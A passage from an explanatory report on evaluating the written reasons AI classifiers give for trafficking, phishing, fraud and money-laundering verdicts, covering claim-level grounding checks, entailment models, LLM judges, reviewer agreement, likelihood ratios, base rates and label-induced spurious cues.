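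The task's design may have encouraged the leap to trafficking. A model that can answer only SAFE or RISKY has no label for "probably a scam, but not trafficking". Once it has written RISKY under a prompt about trafficking, the most natural continuation is a sentence that mentions trafficking. Its explanation also mentions scams and fraudulent schemes, so a careful reader could work out the more likely danger, but someone in a hurry might send a consumer complaint to a trafficking unit.

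### The reason for the SAFE label

The other ad seeks a beauty consultant for a shop called Teso Life. The model's reason again has five points. Every detail in it appears in the ad, but some of the conclusions are weak.

| Claim in the reason | Text in the printed ad | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A contact phone number, which is common in legitimate ads | A number for "Sam, Human Resources Department" | Detail supported, conclusion weak |
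| Asking for legal work status suggests compliance with employment standards | "Legal work status", in a list of job requirements | Stretched |
| Paid leave, medical insurance, a 401K (a US retirement savings plan), bonuses and management training | All five | Supported |
| A raise within two weeks and a clear path to management, which indicate transparency | "salary increase in two weeks" and management in "the fastest 3 months" | Details supported, conclusion generous |
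| No mention of fees or of withholding documents | The ad mentions neither | Supported, but says little |
| No other common indicators of trafficking | A request for "a good image" and a preference for "full-time fairies" | Stretched |

"Legal work status" is a requirement for the applicant, and an employer could check every applicant's papers and still withhold wages. The requirement might keep out some undocumented workers, who are often easier to exploit, but it doesn't show that the employer follows the law. The model may have taken the idea from the few-shot prompt, which lists taxable employment and having a social security number among the signs of a normal job.

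A better reason would compare the ad's terms with a legal standard. *ExploitScan* (Pradhan and Shehory, 2026), a poster about a system still in development, proposes checking whether the advertised wage is below the legal minimum and whether the advertised hours exceed the legal maximum. Its sample ad offers 320 to 500 pounds for a week of up to 55 or 60 hours. At those hours, the pay is between £5.33 and £9.09 an hour, which can be compared with the minimum wage for the year and country in question. The ad also promises "GOOD CONDITIONS", which a model that looked only for reassuring phrases could cite in the ad's favour. The Teso Life ad gives a basic salary "starting from 16", presumably dollars an hour, so a model could have tried the wage check there too.

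The model's point about the phone number conflicts with both the prompt and the data. In the few-shot prompt, contact only by phone or message is a warning sign when the ad names no employer. This ad names one, which is a much better reason for SAFE, but the model doesn't mention it. When Zhou and colleagues ran their ensemble over the whole collection, it flagged 12.1% of ads that used the phone as the main contact method, compared with about 7% of all ads. They also noticed that many safe ads had no phone number. So a phone number is, if anything, slight evidence of risk in this dataset. The model did sensibly advise verifying the contact details.

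The absence of fees and confiscated passports is also weak evidence, because traffickers have no motive to advertise either one and most trafficking ads wouldn't mention them. The claim that the ad shows no other indicators is too strong. "Fairies" is probably a literal translation of a Chinese slang term for young women, and the prompt lists "problematic screening" as a warning sign. A preference for attractive young women is common in beauty retail and doesn't make the ad risky, but the written reason should at least have addressed it.

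### Had the model already seen the answer?

The Teso Life ad appears twice in the appendix, as the input for the SAFE answer and as the paper's example of a safe ad. The few-shot prompt also includes an example of a safe ad, but the printed template has only the word "example" in place of its text. If Zhou and colleagues used the Teso Life ad there, the model had the correct label in its prompt when it labelled the same ad, and perhaps a sample reason to copy. The SAFE answer would then not demonstrate the model's judgement.

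The paper doesn't resolve this. Its main text describes one, two or five examples of each class, drawn from the training data, while the appendix describes one of each. The example of a risky ad doesn't help, because it is a different ad from the Freedom Machines one. It seeks masseuses in Atlanta, aged 43 or under, and offers a room and an income of over $10,000 a month. That ad is much closer to what a trafficking investigator would worry about, but the appendix includes no model answer for it.

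The wording of the two reasons hints that the problem may not arise. Both mention "human trafficking" and "forced labor", phrases that appear in the zero-shot prompt but not in the few-shot one. Neither reason counts warning signs or refers to the two-sign rule. If the answers came from the zero-shot prompt, the model had no examples to copy. But a model could also bring up trafficking without seeing the term in its prompt, and the appendix doesn't list the prompt or model used for each answer.

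Whichever prompt was used, neither reason mentions the escort-site check behind the proxy label, because the model could not see that check. The proxy labels the beauty consultant ad safe because its number didn't match one on an escort site, while the model justified SAFE by citing insurance and paid leave. Those benefits may well have influenced the model, but checking the ad line by line can't establish that.

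### What to keep for an audit

All of these doubts arise because the appendix shows the ads, prompts and answers separately, so nobody outside the team can reconstruct exactly what the model received. A developer can avoid this by saving, for every case, the ad exactly as the program sent it, the full prompt with its examples filled in, the model's name and version, and the raw reply.

The first of these must be the final text the model received, after any shortening, cleaning or translation. The Teso Life ad reads like a translation from Chinese, and the model may have seen the original, in which "fairies" would have been ordinary slang with a clear meaning. Someone who checks the reason against the English version could mark the model down for missing a clue that was obvious in Chinese, or excuse it for missing one that was obscure only in English. With the exact input on file, a single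 text search can show whether an ad really asked for "120 passionate people".

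## Checking whether the cited details are in the record

A reviewer who has the exact input can split a written reason into single claims, find the part of the record that each claim depends on, and label the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) used these labels in *CyberCane* to check the reasons that accompany a phishing detector's verdicts.

Suppose a model gives this reason for flagging the cleaner ad: "The job comes with housing, pay is monthly, the employer will hold the worker's passport, and the ad names no company."

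| Claim | Text it depends on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The job comes with housing | "Housing provided" | Supported |
| Pay is monthly | "Cash paid weekly" | Contradicted |
| The employer will hold the worker's passport | None | Unverifiable |
| The ad names no company | The whole ad | Supported |

Two of the four claims have support, so the reason scores 50%. If the reviewer excluded the passport claim because nothing in the ad can confirm it or rule it out, the score would rise to two out of three, and the model would not be penalized for its most alarming invented detail. Hakim and colleagues therefore keep every claim in the denominator.

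The wording of a claim can change its label. If an ad never mentions passports, it can't confirm or refute "The employer will hold the passport," which is a claim about the employer. But "The ad says the employer will hold the passport" is false, because that claim is about the ad. Reviewers need a rule for both wordings before they start, or the same invented detail will count as an error in one tally and as undecided in another.

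Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, ran this kind of check on a large scale. They had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about 30 companies from official filings, split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each claim with the filings. Depending on the system, the filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of claims, but 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If each of n claims had the same independent probability p of being wrong, the probability of at least one error would be

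P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fraud classifier's reason makes five claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 23%. Real errors tend to cluster, so this calculation can overestimate how many reasons contain an error. It predicts that about 68% of the memos from OpenAI's agent Codex would contain an error, but only 37% did, and those averaged three errors each. An evaluation should therefore report both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of reasons that contain a wrong claim.

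### Matching quotes, names and numbers

Quotations are the easiest claims to check, because a text search can show whether the quoted words are in the record. A quotation can pass this check and still be misleading, such as "housing provided" when the full phrase in the ad is "no housing provided".

A program can look up each cited value in transaction records and other structured data. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) built such a checker for credit card recommendations, where one program picks the cards and a language model explains the choice. The model must list the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim, and the checker compares that list with the data.

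This check is fast and repeatable, but it can be both too strict and too lenient. The checker rejected some correct claims because the model had written 2400.0 where the data had 2400.00. It also passed a claim whose text contained an unsupported phrase, because the model had left the list for that claim empty and the checker had nothing to look up.

A high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean a model invents facts. The checker rejected 47.9% of the claims by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but found no wrong numbers among them. Nearly all the rejected claims broke a rule about which type of evidence a claim must cite.

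A reason can also cite a number that is in the record but use it wrongly. An investment practitioner who read some of Luo and colleagues' memos found figures from the wrong row of a table and confusion between two measures of cash flow. In a fraud case, a model could attach the amount of one transfer to the date of another. Luo and colleagues' checker therefore confirms that a claim and its evidence concern the same company, period, measure and unit before comparing them.

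People reviewed 200 of the claims that this checker had marked as refuted and agreed with it on 188. For the matching review of claims marked as verified, the preprint still has placeholders instead of numbers, so we don't know how many false claims the checker missed.

### Entailment models and LLM judges

Looking up a cited detail in the record fails when the classifier paraphrases it. For example, "The worker gets accommodation" follows from "Housing provided", but the two have no words in common. An entailment model can accept such a paraphrase because it estimates whether one text follows from another.

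In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model (8 billion parameters) for this kind of check. It reads a document and a claim and decides whether a typical reader would agree that the claim is true according to the document. They tested it on 12 tasks, including checks of summaries and of answers based on retrieved documents. The scores below are average macro-F1, which balances performance on supported and unsupported claims and has a maximum of 100.

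| Checker | Average score |
|---|---|
| AlignScore (older specialised model) | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck (older specialised model) | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (general-purpose LLM) | 86.1 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 |

FaithLens did about as well as GPT-5.2 and cost roughly $0.10 to run on 1,200 examples, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. However, none of the 12 tasks involved fraud or trafficking, and its scores ranged from 79.0 to 92.4 across tasks. A team would have to test it on job ads before using it for them.

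It also has only two labels, so an invented passport and a false statement about pay both count as hallucinations. Reviewers who want to separate contradicted claims from unverifiable ones need another step.

Si and colleagues also tested whether splitting claims into smaller facts helps. It raised FaithLens's average by 0.2 points and lowered GPT-5.2's by the same amount. Splitting is probably most useful for showing a reviewer which part of the reason is wrong.

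FaithLens also explains its own decisions. Its training rewarded explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right label, which encourages useful explanations but not necessarily faithful ones.

Another option is to have a general-purpose LLM judge the explanations using a scoring guide. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) did this for explanations of cyberattacks. Five models searched computer logs for signs of attack and explained what they found. When a model correctly found an attack, the judge compared its explanation with a description of what the attacker had done and scored the explanation from 1 to 5.

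Average scores ranged from 3.79 for deciding whether an alert was a real attack to 4.64 for finding an attacker's moves between machines. Two of the researchers also rated 30 explanations by hand. Their ratings agreed moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's scores agreed somewhat better with the researchers' consensus, at 0.58. They were within one point of it 93% of the time, but that is easier to achieve on a five-point scale where most scores are high.

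The scores measure how well an explanation fits the attack, which is slightly different from whether its details appear in the log. The judge received a description that included general information about the attack technique, but not the log itself. An explanation could therefore earn credit for a typical step that never appeared in the log, or lose points for correctly mentioning a harmless file. The scores also leave out false alarms, which were more common than missed attacks.

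A judge that isn't shown the evidence can't measure whether an explanation is grounded in it. Gupta asked GPT-4o to choose the more useful of two credit card explanations without showing it the underlying data. GPT-4o preferred explanations from models given only a summary of the data over ones that had passed the checker. It also chose the first explanation 83% of the time, and swapping the order reversed its choice in 66% of pairs.

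### How reliable are human reviewers?

Researchers often use human judgments to test automatic checkers, but people disagree even on simple questions. Gupta asked three people whether each of 25 claims used only names and numbers from the evidence shown. Pairs of them agreed 74% of the time on average. The majority answer matched the checker's in only half of the cases, partly because the people sensibly treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as the same number and the checker did not.

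Expert ratings of whole explanations are even harder to interpret. *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (Cohen, 2025) tested small language models that run in a web browser and explain whether a page is malicious. A security expert rated 90% of a sample of explanations as correct and sufficient, 8% as partly correct or vague, and about 2% as wrong or containing an invented detail. One explanation cited a request for credit card information that wasn't on the phishing page. Cohen suspects that words such as "secure account" on the page led the model to assume there was one.

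These ratings are encouraging, but only one expert gave them, and Cohen doesn't report how many explanations the expert rated. If there were 50, the 2% would be a single explanation. The expert judged whether each explanation identified the threat, mentioned the key evidence and was clear, which isn't the same as checking every detail.

In one of Cohen's examples, a model lists "multiple hyphens" among the warning signs in the address of a fake Microsoft login page, but the part of the address it quotes has only one. The page really was phishing, so the mistake hardly matters here. A claim-by-claim check would still count the error, but the explanation as a whole could easily be rated "correct and sufficient" despite it.

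### The CyberCane audit

Hakim and colleagues combined automatic checks with a human audit. Their detector decides whether an email is phishing by comparing it with known phishing emails and applying fixed rules. A language model then writes a few short claims about the evidence, and these claims never affect the verdict.

The automatic checker compares the claims with the evidence that the detector stored:

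- A similarity score must match a retrieved email, or a summary of the retrieved scores, to within 0.01.
- A named type of attack must be one whose conditions the email fully meets.
- Claims about links and the sender's authentication must agree with the recorded results.
- Quoted phrases must appear in the email.

The researchers tested this checker on 30 plausible but wrong explanations and nine faithful ones. It rejected all 30 and accepted all nine. An older checker that only looked for keywords rejected 25 of the wrong explanations but accepted the other five, which contained invented similarity scores, because a made-up number still looks like a similarity score.

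This is good evidence that comparing values works better than looking for keywords. But the researchers planted the errors themselves, so the test mainly covers mistakes they had thought of. Even if the 30 were a random sample of wrong explanations, the true miss rate could be around 10% despite a perfect result.

For the human audit, an annotator saw each email next to a panel of the detector's evidence and labelled 260 sentences from the explanations.

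| Sentences | Supported | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 260, with the annotator's labels | 69.2% | 61.5% to 76.5% |
| All 260, after correcting labels that a program could check | 92.7% | 88.9% to 96.0% |
| The 47 that needed judgment | 61.7% | 46.0% to 77.1% |

The first result fell short of the standard Hakim and colleagues had set in advance, which was to call the explanations "largely grounded" only if the lower end of the interval was at least 80%. The annotator also marked 28.8% of sentences as contradicted, far too many to call the explanations "rarely wrong".

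They then noticed that 213 of the sentences only repeated something from the evidence panel, such as a similarity score. They checked these with a program, and 212 were true. The annotator had marked 60 of the 213 as contradicted. Most of those 60 correctly stated that a sender's record existed. Correcting the labels raised support to 92.7% and lowered contradictions to 6.2%. Both figures would have met the original targets, but the researchers still report the targets as missed because they made the correction after seeing the results.

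The corrected figure is probably a fair estimate for all the sentences, but it mostly shows that the model can copy from a panel. About 82% of the sentences only copied from the panel, and a model could raise its score by writing more of them. The remaining 47 sentences are more informative because they required some interpretation. Only 29 had support, and most of the contradicted ones were about urgency or the type of attack.

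Even the 61.7% is uncertain. The sample is small, and the same annotator labelled these 47 sentences, whose labels no program could correct. If the annotator was too quick to mark these as contradicted as well, the true rate of support is higher. The annotator was also one of the paper's authors, and nobody else labelled the sentences, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

A quality check early in the audit missed the problem. The annotator made eight errors on 68 checkable sentences, within the 15% limit, but the check didn't include the type of sentence that later caused most of the errors. Other teams could avoid this by having a program label every sentence it can and human reviewers label only the rest. Two people should label at least part of what the reviewers handle.

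### Claims that something is missing

One email from the audit shows why claims that something is absent need separate treatment. The model wrote that the detector's rules had picked up the word "urgent". The word was in the subject line, but the rule for urgent language applies only to the body, so it found nothing. The checker correctly marked the claim as contradicted. If the model had instead written that the email contained no urgent language, the claim would have been false but still matched the stored evidence.

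A single passage can support a claim that something is in the record, but confirming that something is absent requires a search of the whole record. A checker that retrieves only the most relevant passages, or reads a long log in pieces, may find a passage that refutes a claim of absence, but it can't confirm that no such passage exists.

The search also has to cover other wordings, since an ad may ask for a deposit, a training payment or a small investment without using the word "fee". If the search finds no mention of fees in any wording, that supports the claim "the ad mentions no fees" but not "there are no fees".

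Luo and colleagues' results suggest that false claims of absence can be common in some systems and rare in others. Codex wrote 132 times that a company hadn't disclosed a figure that was in the filings, and these errors made up about a third of its contradicted claims. One memo about Home Depot contained this error in three sections, although the company had reported the figure, a 0.8% rise in comparable sales. Of the other three systems, one made the error twice and two never did. The memos were about investments, so the rates may not carry over to fraud. However, a checker that tests only claims that something is in the record would have missed all of these errors.

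Templates can cause similar problems without any language model. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a system that drafts parts of reports on suspected money laundering. Some of its alerts rest on specific payments and others on an overall indicator, but the system used the same template for both, so one draft gave "0 related payment(s)" as the basis for an alert that actually rested on an indicator. The developers fixed this by giving each kind of alert its own wording. A checker that only compared numbers would have missed the error, because zero was the correct number.

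### Invented details in reports on financial crime

Few published figures show how often the details cited by fraud and money laundering classifiers are in the record. The review *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes the evidence on fraud detection as uneven and calls for testing whether systems retrieve the right evidence, as well as testing their answers.

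In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) had language models decide whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate alerts about possible money laundering, and cite evidence for each decision. In one version, the model saw only a summary of the alert and some transactions. In another, it also received relevant policies, customer information and similar past cases.

| Measure | Alert and transactions only | With retrieved evidence |
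|---|---|---|
| Citations that point to a real source | 62% | 96% |
| Sentences whose cited source contains the names and values they mention | 54% | 83% |
| Rate of wrong numbers, dates or order of events | 11% | 6% |
| Rate of claims about policies that don't exist | 14% | 5% |

Retrieved evidence clearly helped, but about one sentence in six still lacked support. The true share may be higher, because the measure checks whether the cited source contains the right names and values, and a sentence could pass while misdescribing how they relate. The system also sent drafts back for repair when it detected an error, so the first drafts were probably worse. The alerts were synthetic, and models might do better or worse with a real bank's records.

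In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied reports at the Singapore bank OCBC. A classifier flags possible money mule accounts, which are accounts used to pass on stolen money. A language model then receives the ten features that most influenced the classifier's score, with numbers for how much each one mattered, and writes a report for the analyst.

Evaluators rated reports on 20 confirmed cases for factual accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5. The three models averaged 4.20, 3.65 and 2.55, although all three were instructed to cite only the features provided. One of the most common errors, which a simple lookup would catch, was exaggerating how much a feature had mattered, sometimes by a factor of ten. Another was misunderstanding the ratio of incoming to outgoing money, which is harder to catch because the model may quote the ratio correctly but explain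 it wrongly.

The bank chose the most accurate of the three models, and its analysts said the reports made alerts easier to assess. Zhang and colleagues still warn that some reports may subtly misrepresent the evidence, and they recommend regular human checks. Twenty cases are enough to show that the models differ, but too few to estimate how often the chosen model makes a serious mistake.

Neither set of figures gives the share of reports that contain at least one invented detail, which a bank would need to decide how many reports to recheck. The trafficking classifier's reason includes details missing from the printed ad, but they may not be invented, since the model may have read a longer version.

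### A grounded reason can still be unfaithful

Torres and colleagues point out that a model can cite relevant evidence and still base its decision on something else. Suppose the model gives this reason for flagging the cleaner ad: "Pay is in cash, and the contact gives only a first name." Both claims match the ad, so every checker described here should accept them, and the reason would score 100%. But the reason leaves out the housing, which affected the label, and the cash it cites had no effect.

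## When weak cues are turned into strong claims

To judge how far a claim such as "The employer provides housing so that the worker cannot leave" overreaches, we need to know how much more common offers of housing are in trafficking ads than in ordinary ones, and how common trafficking ads are overall.

### How much a cue can support

The likelihood ratio (LR) of a cue is its frequency among risky records divided by its frequency among safe ones:

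LR = P(cue | risky) ÷ P(cue | safe)

A ratio of 1 means the cue is equally common in both groups and doesn't help tell them apart. A ratio above 1 favours the risky label, and a ratio below 1 favours the safe one.

The base rate is the share of all records that are risky. To combine it with the likelihood ratio, convert it to odds, which are the chance that a record is risky divided by the chance that it is safe, and multiply:

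odds after seeing the cue = LR × odds before

A reason can easily mention how common a feature is in trafficking ads but omit how common it is in ordinary ads. In the RISKY reason that Zhou and colleagues print, the model describes one feature of the ad as "a common strategy" in trafficking recruitment. Even if that is true, the feature is evidence of trafficking only if it is rarer in ordinary ads. Taking "most trafficking ads have this feature" to mean "most ads with this feature are trafficking" is a mistake known from criminal trials as the prosecutor's fallacy.

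### A worked example

The manual audit by Zhou and colleagues provides both halves of the fraction. Coders found at least one indicator in 95.6% of the risky ads (239 of 250) and 5.3% of the safe ones (9 of 170), so

LR = 0.956 ÷ 0.053 ≈ 18.

In the full dataset, 3.3% of ads have the risky label. Out of 10,000 such ads, 330 would be risky and 9,670 safe. About 315 of the risky ads would contain an indicator, and so would about 512 of the safe ones. The chance that an ad with an indicator has the risky label is therefore

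315 ÷ (315 + 512) ≈ 38%.

Indicators are 18 times as common in risky ads as in safe ones, but safe ads outnumber risky ones by 29 to 1, so an ad that contains an indicator is still more likely to be safe. The audit is better at identifying safe ads than risky ones, since an ad with no indicator has only about a 0.2% chance of having the risky label.

The 38% is uncertain because it depends heavily on the share of safe ads that contain an indicator. Nine of the 170 sampled safe ads did, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8% to 9.8%. That range alone would put the estimate between about 25% and 54%. Zhou and colleagues also don't report whether the coders knew each ad's label, which could have influenced what they noticed.

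The base rate depends partly on how the researchers built the dataset. They started with 1,605 risky ads and searched the web for more ads with the same phone numbers, to give their classifiers more training examples. With only the original 1,605 risky ads, the base rate would be about 1.9%, and an ad with an indicator would have about a 26% chance of being labeled risky. The rate also varies by industry. Their final classifier flagged about 60% of massage ads but only 0.7% of clerical ones, so no single base rate suits every ad.

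The ratio of 18 is for finding at least one indicator of any kind. It doesn't apply to any single cue, such as housing or high pay, but written reasons usually cite single cues. Some indicators on the list could have a ratio near 1 and seem informative only because they are grouped with stronger ones.

Finally, the risky label is only a proxy for trafficking, and nobody knows what share of the ads labelled risky came from traffickers. If half of them did, none of the ads labelled safe did, and indicators were equally common in both halves of the risky group, an ad with an indicator would have about a 19% chance of coming from a trafficker.

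### The same indicators in ordinary ads

The audit suggests that indicators are rare in ordinary ads, but an earlier study of 430 ads on a major Lithuanian website for people seeking work abroad found at least one commonly used indicator of labour trafficking in 98.4% of them. The study, *"Spotting the signs" of trafficking recruitment online* (Volodko, Cockbain and Kleinberg, 2020), concluded that some indicators may be normal features of this job market.

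An indicator that common can hardly change the chance of trafficking. If T stands for "this ad comes from a trafficker", then

P(T | indicator) = P(indicator | T) × P(T) ÷ P(indicator) ≤ P(T) ÷ 0.984,

because P(indicator | T) can't be more than 1. If 3.3% of the ads on the site came from traffickers, finding an indicator would raise the chance to 3.35% at most.

Zhou and colleagues cite this study as a source for their indicators, yet their coders found them in only 5.3% of safe ads. Differences between the ads may explain part of the gap, since employers who recruit abroad often have to offer housing and those hiring a local shop assistant don't. The two teams may also have set different thresholds for what counts as vague duties or unusually high pay. A likelihood ratio is therefore valid only for the indicators, coding method and ads used to calculate it. A model that learned its warning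 signs from one job market can easily overstate their significance in another.

The problem also arises in ads for sex work. Giommoni and Ikwu found that only 19.0% of the UK ads they studied had no trafficking indicator. By the same calculation, finding an indicator multiplies the chance of trafficking by at most 1.23. They propose using the indicators as a quick first screen before more accurate tools. Setting aside a fifth of the ads could save investigators a lot of time if few of those ads involve trafficking. But a reason that presents one of these indicators as evidence of trafficking goes well beyond what a first screen can support. Buonaguidi, who reviewed the literature on trafficking indicators, is more sceptical and rejects the idea that algorithms alone can identify victims.

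### Testing cues against investigated cases

The best way to address these doubts is to compare ads from known trafficking cases with other ads and see which cues differ. The US National Institute of Justice's *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024) describes a study that did this for escort ads. The researchers read police and prosecution files to decide which cases met the federal definition of trafficking, then tested 27 possible indicators on more than 1,600 ads.

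Only four of the indicators strongly predicted trafficking: hiding the phone number from software, stating the person's ethnicity, assuring clients that the person is trustworthy, and hinting that the person is under 18. Even hints that the person is under 18 need caution, because sex workers who aren't trafficked also use them as marketing. Stated ages under 23 did not predict trafficking, and language about screening clients did not in most cases.

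In the study, ads with phrases such as "new in town" were 70% less likely to be associated with trafficking than with other sex work, although investigators often read such phrases as a sign that traffickers are moving victims around. A focus group of police, prosecutors and victim advocates was surprised that so many of the cues its members usually treated as signs of trafficking had failed to indicate it. A language model that has learned from what such professionals write would probably make the same mistakes, and professionals would probably agree with its reasons.

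Effect sizes are also easy to misread. According to the National Institute of Justice, hiding the phone number raised the likelihood of trafficking "by almost 12 times". That figure is probably an odds ratio, which compares the odds of trafficking with the cue to the odds without it. For a cue that is more common in trafficking ads, the odds ratio is always larger than the likelihood ratio. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, for example, the likelihood ratio is 18 but the odds ratio is 389. A classifier could therefore be exaggerating considerably if it wrote that an ad with a hidden number was 12 times as likely to involve trafficking.

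These results don't carry over directly to job ads, because the researchers left out ads that recruited victims, according to the record of the study's data, *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*. They also called for others to repeat the study with more data.

### Job ads that led to forced labour

For *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment*, Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) obtained 164 job ads from the case files of anti-slavery charities working in the UK, Nepal and Bangladesh. In each case, a worker had taken the advertised job and ended up in conditions that met the International Labour Organization's indicators of forced labour. The researchers compared these ads with 300 from employers that the charities' experts had vetted.

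The table shows their results as likelihood ratios. The last column gives the chance that an ad with each cue leads to forced labour, assuming 3.3% of all ads do. The 3.3% comes from the trafficking dataset and is illustrative, since the true rate is unknown.

| Cue in the ad | Forced-labour ads | Legitimate ads | Likelihood ratio | Chance at a 3.3% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa or sponsorship | 48.8% | 3.7% | 13 | 31% |
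| WhatsApp contact | 24.4% | 7.0% | 3.5 | 11% |
| Urgent language | 27.4% | 38.0% | 0.7 | 2% |
| Words about money | 47.6% | 68.0% | 0.7 | 2% |

In the researchers' sample, 35% of ads led to forced labour, and an ad that mentioned a visa had an 88% chance of doing so. At a base rate of 3.3%, that chance would be 31%. A developer who tests a classifier on a sample with many risky ads may find its confident reasons justified, then discover that the same wording overstates the risk on a real job board.

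Urgent language was slightly more common in the legitimate ads. Yet the paper's made-up example of a deceptive ad opens with "URGENT HIRING" and tells readers not to miss their chance. The expectation that traffickers write this way evidently persists even among researchers whose data don't support it. Spelling mistakes, another popular warning sign, were not significantly more common in either group.

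### How far to trust the forced-labour data

Labels from the charities' casework are much closer to the truth than a phone-number match, but they are hard for outsiders to check. To protect victims, the charities did not share case files or testimonies with the researchers, who say they can't document the charities' verification procedures in detail. Each ad has one label from one organisation, so the researchers can't measure how often two experts would agree.

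The legitimate ads are a bigger problem. Siraj and colleagues write that they matched the two groups on industry, skill level and geographic route. But they attribute the gap in visa language to exploiters advertising jobs abroad while legitimate employers advertise domestic ones. If so, the visa cue may mostly separate foreign jobs from local ones. On the Lithuanian website, where every ad is for work abroad, the cue's likelihood ratio could be close to 1.

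References to work permits may also be weaker evidence than they appear, even though they occurred in 28.7% of the forced-labour ads and none of the legitimate ones. Lawful employers hiring from abroad would also have to deal with work permits, and the comparison group seems to include few of them. A reason that cited a work permit as a sign of forced labour would be unfair to employers who follow immigration rules.

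Siraj and colleagues acknowledge that choosing reputable employers may make the two groups look easier to separate than they would be in practice. The study is good evidence that some popular cues are weak, but less convincing evidence about which cues are strong.

### Do several weak cues add up?

One could defend a reason that lists five weak cues by arguing that together they make a strong case. Siraj and colleagues tested this by ranking 93 ads, 33 of which had led to forced labour, in several ways. Counting warning words put 16 of the 33 among the first 33 ads, compared with about 12 for a random order. A model that combined 154 text and image features put 30 there.

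Combinations of cues can work very well, but counting red flags barely beat chance. A model that learned a separate weight for each of the same warning words did better, with an AUC of 0.867 (0.5 is chance). This is no doubt partly because urgency and money words point towards legitimate ads, while a simple count treats them as warnings. The two-sign rule in the trafficking prompt is also a count, although its signs are broader than single words.

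The model with 154 features also relied on information that a written reason would rarely mention. Its most influential feature was a readability score based on word and sentence length, and the average amount of red in the image ranked fourth. Siraj and colleagues warn that small, honest employers may also use simple words and poor pictures. "The ad uses short words" sounds like a weak reason, and a model overstates it by writing "the unprofessional language suggests a trafficker."

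Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the cues are independent within each group. For an ad that mentions both a visa and WhatsApp,

13.2 × 3.5 ≈ 46,

which at a 3.3% base rate gives a 61% chance of forced labour. But if overseas recruiters generally use WhatsApp, both cues partly reflect the fact that the job is abroad, and multiplying them counts that fact twice. Visa sponsorship, a work permit, housing and a paid flight could fill four bullet points with what is essentially one piece of evidence. The remedy is to measure how often the cues occur together in each group and use that ratio instead.

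### Cues that the labelling created

Even a high likelihood ratio measured on a large dataset can be misleading, because the labelling method can create it. Rodriguez Perez (2023) encountered this problem with escort ads in *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace*. The project linked ads that shared contact details and labelled a whole group as risky if it contained at least two different phone numbers or email addresses, at least three social media accounts of one type, or places more than 300 miles apart.

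Rodriguez Perez replaced every phone number with a placeholder, trained language models on the labels and measured which words most influenced their predictions. Among the ads that a model was most certain were risky, a recurring pattern was two phone placeholders joined by the word "or". Such an ad meets the labelling rule by itself, so the model had largely learned the rule the project used to make its labels.

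A model could easily explain such a prediction by writing, "The ad lists two phone numbers, which suggests an organised operation." This explanation would overreach, because the dataset contains no independent evidence that two numbers are a sign of trafficking. It would nevertheless be grounded, plausible and perhaps faithful, since the numbers did affect the label. Rodriguez Perez notes that several numbers could indicate organised activity, but attributes the model's certainty to bias in the labels. Raising the threshold to three numbers helped only slightly.

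The trafficking audit may have a milder form of this problem. Every risky ad has a phone number, and the coders' indicators included requests to make contact outside the job board, so the labelling rule may have raised the ratio of 18. Zhou and colleagues removed phone numbers before training their own classifiers, but phrases such as "contact number" may have remained. Also, 10 of the 20 job boards in their data contribute only risky ads. These ads make up 44% of all risky ads before duplicates were removed, so any wording typical of those boards would look like a sign of trafficking.

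Researchers have known about this danger for years. *Always Lurking* (Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2017) drew its risky escort ads from police cases and many of its safe ones at random from the web. If the police cases came from a few regions, a classifier could learn the names of those regions instead of signs of trafficking. The label was also linked to the website. Backpage, then a major site for such ads, accounted for 51.6% of the risky ads and 44.8% of the safe ones.

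That difference is highly significant (p < 0.00001) because the dataset has about 600,000 ads, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.15. A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be too small to matter for one ad. Describing Backpage as "significantly associated with trafficking" in a written reason would be accurate about the dataset and almost useless to an investigator. To stop classifiers from learning such links, Hundman and colleagues recommend removing the biased information or adding safe ads until both groups have a similar mix of places and websites.

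### Grading each claim against its evidence

Overreach can be measured by grading how much each claim asserts and comparing that with what the cue supports. A simple scale for the cleaner ad might look like this:

| Grade | What the claim asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cue is in the ad | "The ad offers housing." |
| 1 | The cue can play a part in trafficking | "Housing that comes with a job can make a worker dependent." |
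| 2 | The cue makes trafficking more likely here | "The offer of housing suggests trafficking." |
| 3 | Trafficking is happening here | "The employer provides housing so that the worker cannot leave." |

The reviewer then decides the highest grade the evidence allows. Expert knowledge of how traffickers operate can justify grade 1. Grade 2 needs a likelihood ratio clearly above 1, measured on similar ads. Grade 3 needs a high probability after accounting for the base rate. If "high" means 90% and the base rate is 3.3%, a cue would need a likelihood ratio of about 264, which is far above that of any cue in the forced-labour table.

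The overreach score is the claim's grade minus the highest grade the evidence supports, or zero if the claim doesn't exceed that grade. Without data on housing, the evidence supports only grade 1, so the claim that the worker cannot leave, which is grade 3, has an overreach score of 2. The exact cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but reviewers can set them in advance and grade claims without seeing the model's label.

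A model could get a perfect score by putting "may" in every sentence. The printed RISKY reason is full of such hedges, but it is still used to support a firm label. Five claims that something "can be" a warning sign don't justify telling a moderator that an ad is probably trafficking, so reviewers should also grade whether all the cues together support the overall conclusion.

### Asking for the opposite label

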